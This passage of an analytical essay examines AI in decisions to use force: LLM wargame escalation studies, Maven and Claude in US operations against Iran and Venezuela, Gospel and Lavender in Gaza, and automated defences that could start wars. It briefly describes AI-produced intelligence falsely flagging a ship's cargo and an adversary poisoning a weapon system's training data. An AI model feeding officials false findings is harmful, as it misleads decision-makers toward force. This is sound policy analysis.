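None of these studies tests a decision like the one about the depot. Payne's includes limited air strikes as an option and Touchent's includes a limited strike, but both concentrate on nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, "use of conventional force" covers both a single missile and an invasion, so the 26 per cent of answers in which Llama recommended it could refer to either. A suitable test would offer the strike, a two-day delay, a protest to the patron state and stronger air defences as options, and would vary the length of the operation separately from the crisis deadline.

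The nuclear rates should therefore carry very little weight in a judgement about limited strikes. The results on forecasting are more relevant. In Payne's games, models often noted that an opponent might soon change its behaviour and still predicted that it would not. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An AI adviser with the same weakness might detect that the militia's patron was losing patience and still tell the cabinet to expect another mild response.

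The options models are given also affect what they recommend. Payne's models never conceded anything, whereas those in the benchmark often recommended no escalation. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers. The alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A staff could add that option to its own list to see whether a model would suggest an alternative.

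Instability may be the most practical concern, because it lets officials repeat a question until they get the answer they want. Suppose a model recommends striking the depot in 20 per cent of runs and waiting in the rest. An official who wants the strike and asks five times has about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation to strike. If only that answer reaches the cabinet, ministers will think the model usually recommends force, when in fact it usually recommends waiting. The staff could prevent this by fixing the wording in advance, running the question many times and reporting every result. The cabinet would then learn that the model had recommended waiting in four runs out of five, and could ask what was different about the other runs.

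## AI in the start, pace and length of recent military operations

Governments rarely publish the advice they receive before using force, so outsiders cannot study AI's part in real decisions as closely as in simulated ones. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of such software, warns that it is difficult to identify a system's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access. The best recent evidence comes from three American operations: the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Public reports still give a fair idea of who started each operation, what AI contributed and whether the operation stayed within its limits.

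### Two short operations

President Trump ordered the strikes of 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel began its air campaign against Iran. American aircraft dropped very large bombs on buried enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site near Isfahan. The American attack lasted one night. Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar the next day, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

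No published evidence shows that an AI system recommended these strikes or influenced Trump's decision. AI may well have helped analysts sort images and intercepted messages, but software that generates targets is least useful for strikes like these, on a few well-known sites. The United States had known about Fordow for more than fifteen years, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited specialists who had studied the site for most of that time.

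Whether the June 2025 operation stayed limited depends on the period considered, as with Clinton's strikes of 1998. It looked limited after a month, but after nine months it looked more like the first round of a far larger war, fought partly over the same nuclear programme. Iran does not treat it as a small, separate episode. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek (O'Connor, 2026), quotes Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, who counts June 2025 and February 2026 as two "wars of aggression" by the United States and Israel.

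Trump also ordered the raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, in which special forces seized Maduro and flew him to New York to face trial. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude with the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets in both Venezuela and Iran. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* also mentions Claude's use in the capture. These reports are some evidence that AI helped carry out the raid, but they do not show that Claude proposed it or estimated how Venezuela would respond.

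The raid on Caracas was small and the fighting ended within hours, but it is harder to describe it as a self-contained operation. It followed months of American strikes on boats that Washington accused of carrying drugs. Trump announced afterwards that the United States would run Venezuela until a transition, which was not a limited political aim.

### The decision to attack Iran

Trump gave the order for Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the war on Iran, on the afternoon of 27 February. About ten hours later, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the first strikes. Two days before the war, negotiators in Geneva were still working on a settlement of the nuclear dispute.

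People close to the decision have given conflicting reasons for it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then have retaliated against American bases. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran was about to strike first, and that Israel had ultimately made the decision. Trump rejected this, saying he might have forced Israel to act because he thought Iran was going to attack. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had wanted to attack Iran for decades. Press reports also describe lobbying by Saudi Arabia, which denies it.

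These accounts disagree about which leader did most to start the war, but none of them mentions a forecast, ranking or recommendation from an AI system. On the public evidence, AI did not determine the decision to go to war, and nothing shows that it shaped the decision. It probably informed the decision, since the intelligence agencies that brief a president now use AI in much of their work. The evidence so far is what the critic in Renic's article would expect.

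The silence about AI is only moderate evidence that it had no greater influence. Officials have argued in public about who wanted the war, and anyone wanting to avoid blame could have pointed to the software. But if an AI estimate had reached Trump as an intelligence agency's finding, AI would not have come up in these arguments. Trump's reliance on his own opinion is perhaps stronger evidence. He maintained that Iran's missile programme could endanger the American mainland, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed that Iran would not be able to build intercontinental missiles until 2035. A president who disregards his own agency's assessment on such a point may be hard to persuade with any forecast, including one produced by AI.

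CNA's commentary *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* suggests a less direct influence. American planners had always concluded that a successful war with Iran would require ground troops and lead to American deaths, but the commentary argues that detailed, AI-generated packages of targets "could have given decision makers the impression" that a war would be quick and low-risk. In that case AI would have shaped the decision without recommending anything, by making war look easier than it was. This is conjecture. A simpler explanation for any optimism in the White House is that Trump had recently ordered two operations that were over within hours.

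### A false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest reported case of AI leading a government towards force involved a much smaller incident than the war. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, CNN reported in September 2026 that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came to light only after the United States had moved forces to make the ship submit to inspection, and one source said the episode nearly started a war.

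If this is accurate, the false finding shaped the decision to send forces, because nobody would otherwise have had a reason to stop that ship. Boarding a ship is a limited use of force, since it involves one vessel and a few hours, but this boarding was dangerous because of how China might have responded.

The account comes from unnamed sources and has been relayed several times. "Intelligence produced by AI" could mean that a model invented the cargo, or that an analyst misread a model's accurate summary. It is also unclear whether the president or someone much lower in rank moved the forces. Still, the episode fits the prediction in Renic's article, since AI influenced a small operation, and the worry that a small operation can leave leaders facing a war they had not been considering.

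Wattan News Agency also reports that Brianna Rosen, a former adviser on the US National Security Council, warned that machines may now influence a decision before it reaches the responsible official. The ship is the best public example of the influence she describes.

### How Maven and Claude produce a list of targets

Much more is publicly known about what AI did after the war with Iran began. The Maven Smart System takes in satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, more than 150 other feeds. Its algorithms search this material for possible military targets. Claude, which runs within Maven, helps planners sort the information and decide which targets matter most.

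The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on reports in The Washington Post and The Guardian, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also suggests which weapon to use, based on what is in stock and how well each type has worked on comparable targets, and it automatically assesses whether a strike would have a legal basis. After an attack, Maven helps to assess the damage, according to Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026), a Bulgarian report on the war.

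Suppose a satellite image shows a new shelter beside a mountain road, and drone footage shows a heavy vehicle driving into it at night. Maven might propose the shelter as a likely hiding place for a missile launcher. It might rank the shelter above a fuel depot because the launcher, unlike the depot, could be moved by morning. It might then suggest a type of bomb that is plentiful and has destroyed similar shelters. An officer would see the proposal with its supporting images and decide whether to approve it.

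Officially, people make these decisions. NDTV quoted a CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, as saying that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". How carefully people check the proposals is much less certain. An anonymous defence technology expert told Banker that approval used to mean printing out documents for a senior commander to review, which took hours and sometimes days. AI is meant to reduce this to minutes or seconds.

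Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow. David Leslie, who studies the ethics of technology at Queen Mary University of London, warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from the consequences of a strike because they have left the thinking to a machine. Some reports link the bombing of a girls' school in Minab on the war's first day to outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI.

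The published accounts do not include how long officers spent on each proposal or how often they rejected one, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI informed, shaped or determined the choice of targets. They also show that the US military has come to depend on Maven. The Decoder reports that over 20,000 military personnel were using it by May 2025, and that a Georgetown University study found one artillery unit doing the work of 2,000 staff with 20 people.

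Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems, after a dispute over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration allowed six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's model, which was still in use when the war began. According to The Washington Post, officials were prepared to use government powers to keep the model if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

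### What the strike counts measure

In most accounts of the campaign, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* takes the 38-day figure from a CENTCOM fact sheet, so it is the military's own count, and the military had an interest in showing how much it had done. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after only one month, but the difference matters little here.

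Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports an initial wave of 900 strikes in 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that considering each strike, because many of them work at the same time. A force that has planned an attack for weeks can also approve fixed targets, such as airfields and headquarters, long before the first aircraft takes off.

The pace fell sharply after the opening day. If there were 1,000 targets on the first day and 12,000 over the next 37, the later average was about 324 a day. Other reports are consistent with this slowdown. Banker gives just over 2,000 targets after four days, and in cash.ch's *US-Militär meldet massive Zerstörung iranischer Streitkräfte*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, announces the 10,000th target in late March. The first day probably used up a stock of targets that planners had already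 prepared, so the roughly 300 a day that followed are a better guide to what the military could sustain with AI's help.

No published source estimates how much of this was due to AI, and the available figures are not enough to work it out. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, while NDTV reports that it produced more than 1,000 options on the first day. Even an exact count would not show how much AI contributed, because Maven may have suggested targets that the US already knew about, such as an air base that had been in American files for thirty years. A better measure would be the number of targets that forces would have struck much later, or not at all, without Maven. To estimate that number, someone would need to compare Maven's suggestions with the target lists that existed before the war.

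Jessica Dorsey, who researches military AI and the laws of war at Utrecht University, told Banker that the coalition against Islamic State hit about 2,000 targets in its first six months, as many as the United States hit in Iran in four days. The faster pace suggests that AI had a large effect, but the campaigns also differed in their targets and aims. Islamic State had no navy, air force or missile industry, and the coalition was not trying to cripple a large state in a week.

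The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a closer comparison. NDTV reports that Cooper said the opening attack on Iran was twice the size of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq. The United States therefore carried out an opening attack about half as large more than twenty years ago, without Maven or a language model. This makes it hard to accept Dawn's claim that the first wave against Iran would have been "logistically impossible" under traditional planning. That wave also required many aircraft, missiles and crews in the right places, which software did not provide.

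Some credit given to Maven is misplaced. O'Connor lists Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among the targets struck on the first day with Maven's help, but according to The Decoder, Israeli missiles killed him.

### Aims and results

The Trump administration said the war was meant to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and navy, prevent it from acquiring a nuclear weapon and end the power of its allied militias. Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government.

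The campaign went well by the military's own measures. In late March Cooper said that it was going to plan. He reported that 92 per cent of Iran's largest naval vessels had been destroyed, missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent, and over two-thirds of the factories making missiles, drones and warships had been damaged or destroyed. He later claimed that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days. A ceasefire began on 8 April, which fits that claim.

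The political results were much worse. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and the uprising Trump had encouraged did not bring down the government. Iran kept its highly enriched uranium underground, and in early April Trump said he did not care about it. The war also created a new problem for the United States, because Iran set out to control shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf.

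Fighting resumed on 8 July, after Iranian attacks on commercial ships. This second campaign was meant to be small. An American official quoted in Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) compared it to a slap and said it might last a day or two, a week or a month, depending on whether Iran kept attacking ships. That wide range suggests the government had not decided in advance when the campaign would end. Iran responded by attacking American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain, and within days the punitive strikes became an attempt to break Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

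The strikes also prepared for larger operations. *US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 15 July that the strikes were hitting Iranian capabilities that the United States would want to destroy before more complex operations. Even if each strike was small, Iran had good reason to doubt that the campaign would stay small.

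The daily strikes stopped after nearly two weeks, when many people expected them to escalate. Ma (2026), writing in Fortune, notes that the pause came a week after Iran killed American troops in Jordan, which crossed Trump's stated red line for returning to all-out war. Setting that red line evidently did not commit him to escalating.

The pause did not resolve the conflict. At the end of August, after another exchange of fire, Trump was again considering limited strikes around the strait. In early December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran would keep the strait closed until the United States met seven conditions, that the American navy was blockading Iranian ports, and that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The campaign's commander had claimed success in under 40 days, but more than nine months after the first attack there was still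 no agreement to end it.

### How a supply of targets could prolong a war

An air campaign can stop because it has achieved its aim, leaders lose patience, weapons run short or no targets remain on the list. Faster target generation makes a campaign less likely to stop for lack of targets.

Suppose a force starts with 1,000 targets and strikes 100 a day. If analysts find 10 new ones a day, the list shrinks by 90 a day and runs out after about 11 days. If software helps them find 90 a day, the list shrinks by only 10 a day and lasts 100 days. If they find 100 a day, it never runs out. A force that strikes k targets a day and adds n new ones will exhaust a list of S targets in S ÷ (k − n) days, provided that k is larger than n. When the two rates are close, a small improvement in the software can make the list last weeks longer.

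When a target list runs out, someone has to ask what further bombing would achieve. A headquarters can put off that question if the list is refilled every night, especially if it measures progress by the number of targets struck. Feldstein thinks something like this happened over Iran. He told O'Connor that the systems were there to generate as many valuable targets as possible, while leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not prove them right. This is a plausible reading by a well-informed outsider, though he does not say which leaders made the mistake or when.

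Target generation can widen a war as well as lengthen it. Once the obvious military sites have been destroyed, the software can keep producing people and buildings to strike only if its users accept less important targets. A commander who would never have asked for a list of minor depots may approve them one at a time when the software recommends them.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, is the usual example of this danger. Gospel proposes buildings and equipment to strike, while Lavender identifies people as suspected militants from their contacts, communications and movements. Dawn reports that Gospel can produce 100 targets in less than two weeks, whereas human officers might produce 50 in a year. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, has claimed 100 new targets a day. These figures imply increases of more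 than fiftyfold and about seven hundredfold. They differ too much to support a precise argument, but both describe a large change.

Sources in Israeli intelligence told journalists that in earlier operations in Gaza, the air force had run out of targets once Hamas's leaders went into their tunnels. New AI systems, they said, let it pursue many more junior members. In the first six weeks of the war, Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets. If the sources are right, AI removed a limit that had helped restrain earlier bombing by widening the class of people the army was prepared to attack.

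The Israeli army rejects much of this account. It has said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. The two sides may partly be describing the same tool in different words, since a database that scores people by their resemblance to known militants could also be called a system for predicting who is one. The main disagreement is about how much checking took place, and outsiders cannot settle it without the army's records.

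Even if the critics are right about Lavender, the evidence that AI lengthened the war that began in 2023 is weak. Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day refers to the fighting of May 2021, which lasted 11 days. The war of 2014, before these systems were in wide use, lasted about seven weeks. The war that began in 2023 went on for two years, but Israel's government also had far larger aims. It wanted to destroy Hamas and recover the hostages, and would probably have fought for a long time even with slower analysts. The case that AI made the bombing heavier and extended it to less important people is considerably stronger.

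### When the Hormuz targets ran out

The second test is Iran in July 2026. O'Connor writes that Cooper told the White House that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), shows that Cooper was talking about the two-week campaign around the strait. Five months of AI-assisted bombing had not left Iran without targets, since about 20 per cent of those designated for Operation Epic Fury remained unstruck. If the 13,000 struck by April were the other 80 per cent, roughly 3,250 were left.

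Axios does not mention AI, so the episode is only indirect evidence about it, but it still counts against the strongest version of the fear about target generation. The military that had Maven finished its target list in two weeks, and its commander then advised the president to stop. One stretch of coast has a limited number of radars, launchers and boats. Software can find them faster but cannot add to them, so a force that also strikes them faster reaches the end of its list sooner.

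The same advice shows how a longer target list can widen a war. Cooper said a possible next step was to resume major combat operations and finish the remaining 20 per cent. He saw no point in continuing the smaller campaign unless Trump chose to do that. Trump therefore had to choose between stopping and starting a much larger operation whose targets were already listed. In the days before, he had been leaning towards the larger operation.

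He had several reasons to pause besides the list. General Caine had warned that a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, could make it hard to protect American forces and their allies. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) adds that Omani officials were travelling to Tehran for talks, and that two senior regional officials said the United States had paused to avoid disrupting them. AI systems cannot produce more interceptors, and a shortage of them may limit future campaigns more than a shortage of targets.

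Later events suggest a danger of repeated strikes on repaired targets, which is more modest than the danger of an endless target list. *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (Axios, 2026) describes a plan to stop Iran from rebuilding its radars and missiles near the strait. A target that the enemy repairs goes back on the list, and surveillance software may notice each repair within hours. A government that wants to keep the strait's defences broken could then have a reason to strike every few weeks for years, without deciding to fight a long war.

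### The case that speed keeps operations short

Supporters of these systems can, however, make a good argument that faster targeting shortens conflicts. An attacker who needs three weeks to find an enemy's missile launchers gives the enemy three weeks to use them, and each salvo creates pressure to retaliate. If the attacker can find and hit most of them on the first night, the fighting may end there. The Week quotes Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University who studies how militaries select targets, as saying that AI's speed and scale let the United States carry out "assassination-style strikes" while also destroying Iran's ability to fire back with ballistic missiles. He says this would have taken days or weeks in earlier wars.

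Better information can shorten a mission in other ways. A raiding party that knows which room a man is sleeping in can leave sooner. A quick, accurate damage report spares pilots from returning to a building they have already destroyed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, said that AI had cut the time needed to pass intelligence to aircrews from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. Pilots who learn of a missile battery in time are less likely to be shot down, so their government is less likely to have to mount a rescue or to retaliate for their deaths.

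AI could also prolong a war. A war in which few Americans die is easier to continue, and CNA's commentary describes the hope of fighting a major adversary "indefinitely" from a distance. An AI system that recommends weapons according to the stocks available may also help a military make its bombs last longer. Efficiency reduces the lives and munitions used up each day, but whether leaders then choose a shorter or longer war depends on what they want to achieve.

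*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased when the United States introduced the technology. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, since the pattern of strikes may have changed for other reasons, but it does mean that AI's claimed precision can't be assumed to reduce civilian deaths and the anger and reprisals that can follow them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

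The best examples of short operations are the June strikes, which targeted Fordow and two other sites, and the Maduro raid, which targeted one man. The supporters' argument may well apply to the raid. But the war of February 2026 was meant to change what Iran, a state of about 90 million people, could do, and perhaps who governed it. This difference in aims explains the difference in length at least as well as the software, which US forces used in both Venezuela and Iran.

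Iran's naval mines show why fast, accurate strikes were not enough. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reports that Cooper told senators American forces had destroyed more than 90 per cent of Iran's 8,000 mines. This is an excellent result measured by targets found and destroyed, but it could leave Iran with several hundred mines, and a handful may be enough to deter a captain from entering the strait. British naval monitors recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in the region in November. A commander who asked the software to track how many ships were getting through, rather than how many targets remained, would have had a better idea of when further bombing had stopped helping.

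## Automated defences that could start a war without a political decision

In the operations described so far, leaders gave the order to attack. Automated self-defence needs no such order at the time, and may respond before any officer or minister knows something has happened. This is the strongest challenge to the prediction that AI will not be the main factor in whether a war starts, because a rule in software would determine the outcome on the day.

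Leaders would make the political decision in advance, when they authorised the system. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who co-wrote the 2018 article on machine learning and force, regards this as a kind of delegation. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she compares it with President Eisenhower's decision to authorise seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons. More recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without asking them first. Deeks worries that such delegations dilute civilian command and obscure who really made the decision, and that the delegate may not act as the president would have wished.

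The second worry is greater when authority is delegated to a machine. A general with standing authority to fire will know whether peace talks are under way and may check with the government before firing, whereas an automated system simply applies the rule it was given. A minister who approves a rule in March for returning fire at sea has accepted some risk of war, but has not decided to fight a particular neighbour during negotiations in October.

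### How a first exchange happens

An automated clash has six steps. Sensors detect an event, software classifies it, a rule links that classification to a response, and the system carries out the response. The adversary then interprets the response and replies.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) borrows a hypothetical example from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border in the snow, each patrol accompanied by a robot with a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot detects the shots and classifies them as an attack. In less than a second, both robots fire at the soldiers, leaving a dozen dead or injured.

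The Russian robot correctly detected that somebody had fired, and most armies allow their soldiers to return fire. Its error was in classifying the shot. A sentry who had seen the man fall might well have avoided that error, but would have needed more than a second. The example ends with people back in charge. Each government examines the wreckage and either accepts that there was an accident or blames the other side.

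Even a very reliable classifier will make such errors if it runs for long enough. Suppose a navy has 50 armed underwater vehicles that each meet 200 foreign vessels a year, and the software mistakes an innocent vessel for an attacker once in 10,000 encounters. The navy should expect about one attack on an innocent vessel a year. If real attacks come once in ten years and the vehicles detect every one, about ten out of eleven responses will be mistakes, for the same reason that most warnings of rare wars are false.

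### Defences that can hit back

Navies have used automated defences for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on a warship, can shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor firing it. It aims at the missile, not at the ship or base that launched it. Deeks and colleagues write that existing automated response systems tend to be fixed defences like this, which react to incoming threats and limit the harm. Such systems can make fatal mistakes, as the Patriot accidents showed, but they do not then attack the enemy's bases.

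Deeks and colleagues expect machine learning to make a much wider range of automated defences possible, including systems that draw on the resources of a whole armed force and launch counter-attacks. An uncrewed underwater vehicle might detect an object, analyse its movements, classify it as a foreign weapons platform and respond almost instantly if the platform fired a missile. Programmers might also let the vehicle fire at a platform that seemed about to attack. A false alarm in such a system could sink another state's ship, while one in a point defence usually only wastes ammunition.

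Some weapons already find and attack targets by themselves. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radars and destroys them once someone has activated it. The Harpy is more aggressive than the Phalanx, but a person has usually decided to use force before launching it. A system that combines features of the two, staying on watch for months and attacking the source of a threat when its rule applies, poses a greater risk of starting a war.

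States will probably feel the most pressure to build such automated defences in cyberspace, because attacks there happen too fast for people to respond. As far as Deeks and colleagues knew in 2018, most cyber defences only protected their own networks, by blocking traffic or disconnecting from outside networks. A state could add a "hack-back" that disabled the attacking computers. It could also hide code in an adversary's networks in advance and let its defences trigger that code to cause physical damage. The US military's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not cover cyber operations, which left the military freer to develop automated responses there.

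A lawful hack-back would be hard to program. The software would have to classify an intrusion as an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference, and then keep its response necessary and proportionate. An attacker could also exploit the automated response. Deeks and colleagues imagine an aggressor that routes its attack through a third state's power grid or other critical infrastructure, so that the victim's automatic response damages the infrastructure and the third state retaliates. Two states with automated defences might enter an armed conflict before either government was aware of it.

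Their remedy is to let the software do only the minimum needed to stop an attack, alert a human, and leave any wider counter-offensive to political and military leaders. This limit would give up less than it seems to. The need for speed is a good argument for disconnecting a network at once, but a weaker one for destroying the attacker's computers, which will often still be there in an hour. It is weaker still when the defender does not yet know whose computers they are. The argument for striking back quickly is stronger when an attack continues after the defender has disconnected everything it can.

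Deeks and colleagues also agree with much of what Renic's imagined critic says. They find it hard to imagine a state letting a computer make the final decision to go to war, and for now they regard the idea as science fiction. But they worry that a state might delegate a narrower decision, about responding to one kind of attack, and then find that it had also delegated the decision to go to war.

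### Three accidents at sea

In later work, Deeks describes three scenarios involving armed autonomous underwater vehicles, which a country called State A has built for self-defense.

In the first scenario, the system is flawed. State A's vehicles stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at the source of any attack, or threatened attack, from the air or sea. The vehicles have passed the military's standard tests, both during development and in realistic conditions. Two warships from State B then cross State A's territorial waters peacefully, as international law allows. The vehicles classify the warships as an imminent threat and sink them. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing, excessive sensitivity to threats or use in unsuitable waters, and the developers may never find out which.

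In the second scenario, State B sabotages State A's vehicles by poisoning their training data so that they detect threats where none exist. State B knows the vehicles may fire at something harmless, though it does not necessarily want them to. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory. In another version, State B hacks the vehicles after State A has finished testing them.

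In the third scenario, fighting starts without a fault or sabotage. State A's vehicles detect State B's vehicles just outside State A's territorial waters. State A's vehicles move closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, to learn about the other vehicles' weapons and electronic signatures. State B's vehicles have a rule to jam any adversary's active sonar, and they do so. State A's vehicles have a rule to treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots near its source, so they fire. State B's vehicles have a rule to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they fire missiles and sink all of State A's vehicles.

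In the third scenario, the fight starts with a warning shot, which State A's designers had included to avoid one. A human crew would know from a deliberate near miss that the other side could have hit them and chose not to. State B's vehicles do not distinguish a warning shot from an attack, because their rule covers any object that shoots towards them.

### How careful a state has to be

Deeks uses the scenarios to ask how careful a state must be for a mistaken use of force to be lawful. The UN Charter does not specify this standard of care. It permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which might impose strict liability, making it illegal to defend against an attack that never happened, however careful the state has been.

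States have tended to favour a more lenient standard. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several others seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested excusing honest and objectively reasonable mistakes when a state has to react on the spot. Deeks, also tentatively, takes good faith and objective reasonableness as the baseline.

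She thinks this requires enough good training data for an automated system, thorough testing and a proper legal review of the weapon. More controversially, she thinks that before deployment the state should also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have its own experts try to hack it, and test it against an opposing AI system. If governments think that a reasonable state would not go so far, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution".

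In the first scenario, the legality of State A's attack depends on which standard applies. Strict liability would make the attack unlawful. Under the reasonableness standard it might be lawful, but State A would have to prove that it had taken proper care, and might owe compensation anyway. Deeks doubts that State A could meet the higher standard, since testing of that kind should have exposed the error.

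In the second scenario, State A's responsibility depends largely on when State B poisoned its data. If the poisoning came before State A's weapons review, State A is probably responsible, because a reasonable state would have protected its data and discovered the damage. If it came later, despite sensible security, State A could argue that it had met the standard of a reasonable state, or that the attack was an unforeseen event beyond its control. The case against State B is stronger if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire missiles at somebody.

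The third scenario is the hardest, because no single rule was plainly unlawful. Under the US Navy's handbook, warning shots are not a use of force, and State B's vehicles could reasonably treat shots in international waters as hostile. Deeks still thinks the better argument is that both states were unreasonable, because jamming is not very threatening, State A could have required milder warnings first, and both states should have expected to meet other uncrewed vehicles. She suggests that such an encounter might have been an excusable surprise in 2015 but is now foreseeable.

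Agreeing on a standard could help prevent wars as well as assign blame. Deeks hopes that a victim would react more predictably to an accident if states had settled in advance how the law treats one. But the victim has to believe it was an accident. To show that it took reasonable care, State A might have to reveal how a secret weapon works, including weaknesses that State B could exploit, and it would have to do so within hours.

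### Why two working systems can escalate together

The problem in Deeks's third scenario arose from the combination of the sides' rules, so testing each side's vehicles separately would not have revealed it. If ten navies each have their own system, there are 45 pairs, and a software update to one system changes nine of them. No navy can test against all its rivals' systems, since the rules that matter most are secret.

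Small errors can also build up between two systems. Suppose each replies with as much force as it thinks it has received, but overestimates that force by 20 per cent. After ten replies, the force is about six times what it was at the start, although both systems' records show only proportionate responses. If each system underestimated the force by 20 per cent, the force would fall to about a tenth of its starting level. Designers could therefore make a clash die out by programming each reply to be somewhat weaker than the action that provoked it. They may be reluctant, because an adversary that discovered the rule could exploit it.

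Interacting algorithms have caused similar trouble in finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in one afternoon. US regulators traced the fall partly to one investor's program, which sold futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, puts the loss at around one trillion dollars within minutes.

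The comparison supports the claim that programs can do what their owners intended and still produce a result that none of the owners wanted. It fails in other respects, and some of these differences make the military case worse. An exchange has an operator who can stop all trading at once, and in 2010 an automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough to halt the fall there, but nobody has the authority to pause two navies. Deaths at sea also can't be reversed the way a fall in prices can, and Schwartz and Horowitz make the same point about even a single nuclear weapon.

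The comparison, however, makes a war started by algorithms look too likely in one respect. Trading programs can buy and sell the same contracts thousands of times because each trade costs almost nothing. An underwater vehicle carries only a few missiles, and once it has fired them or sunk, the exchange ends unless other forces join in. In most armed forces, somebody still has to order them to do so. A state that linked its vehicles, aircraft and missile batteries into one automated network would remove this limit.

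### Why a clash between machines may stay small

Leaders have several ways to end such a clash, and the easiest is to accept the loss without retaliating. Nobody dies in Deeks's third scenario. In June 2019, Iran deliberately shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An admitted accident should be easier to forgive than a deliberate attack.

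A government can also disown what its machines did. State A can switch off its vehicles, apologise, pay compensation and show the victim some of the evidence. Deeks thinks that a cautious State C, if it believed State A's account, should conclude that it need not use force in reply. But a state that sank a rival's ship on purpose could also blame a fault, and the more often states make this excuse, the less anybody will believe it.

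Communication would help with both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported in September 2026 that the United States and China would create a mechanism for dealing with AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement gave few details. Such a channel would be too slow to stop the first exchange, which may last seconds, but the two governments could use it before the second.

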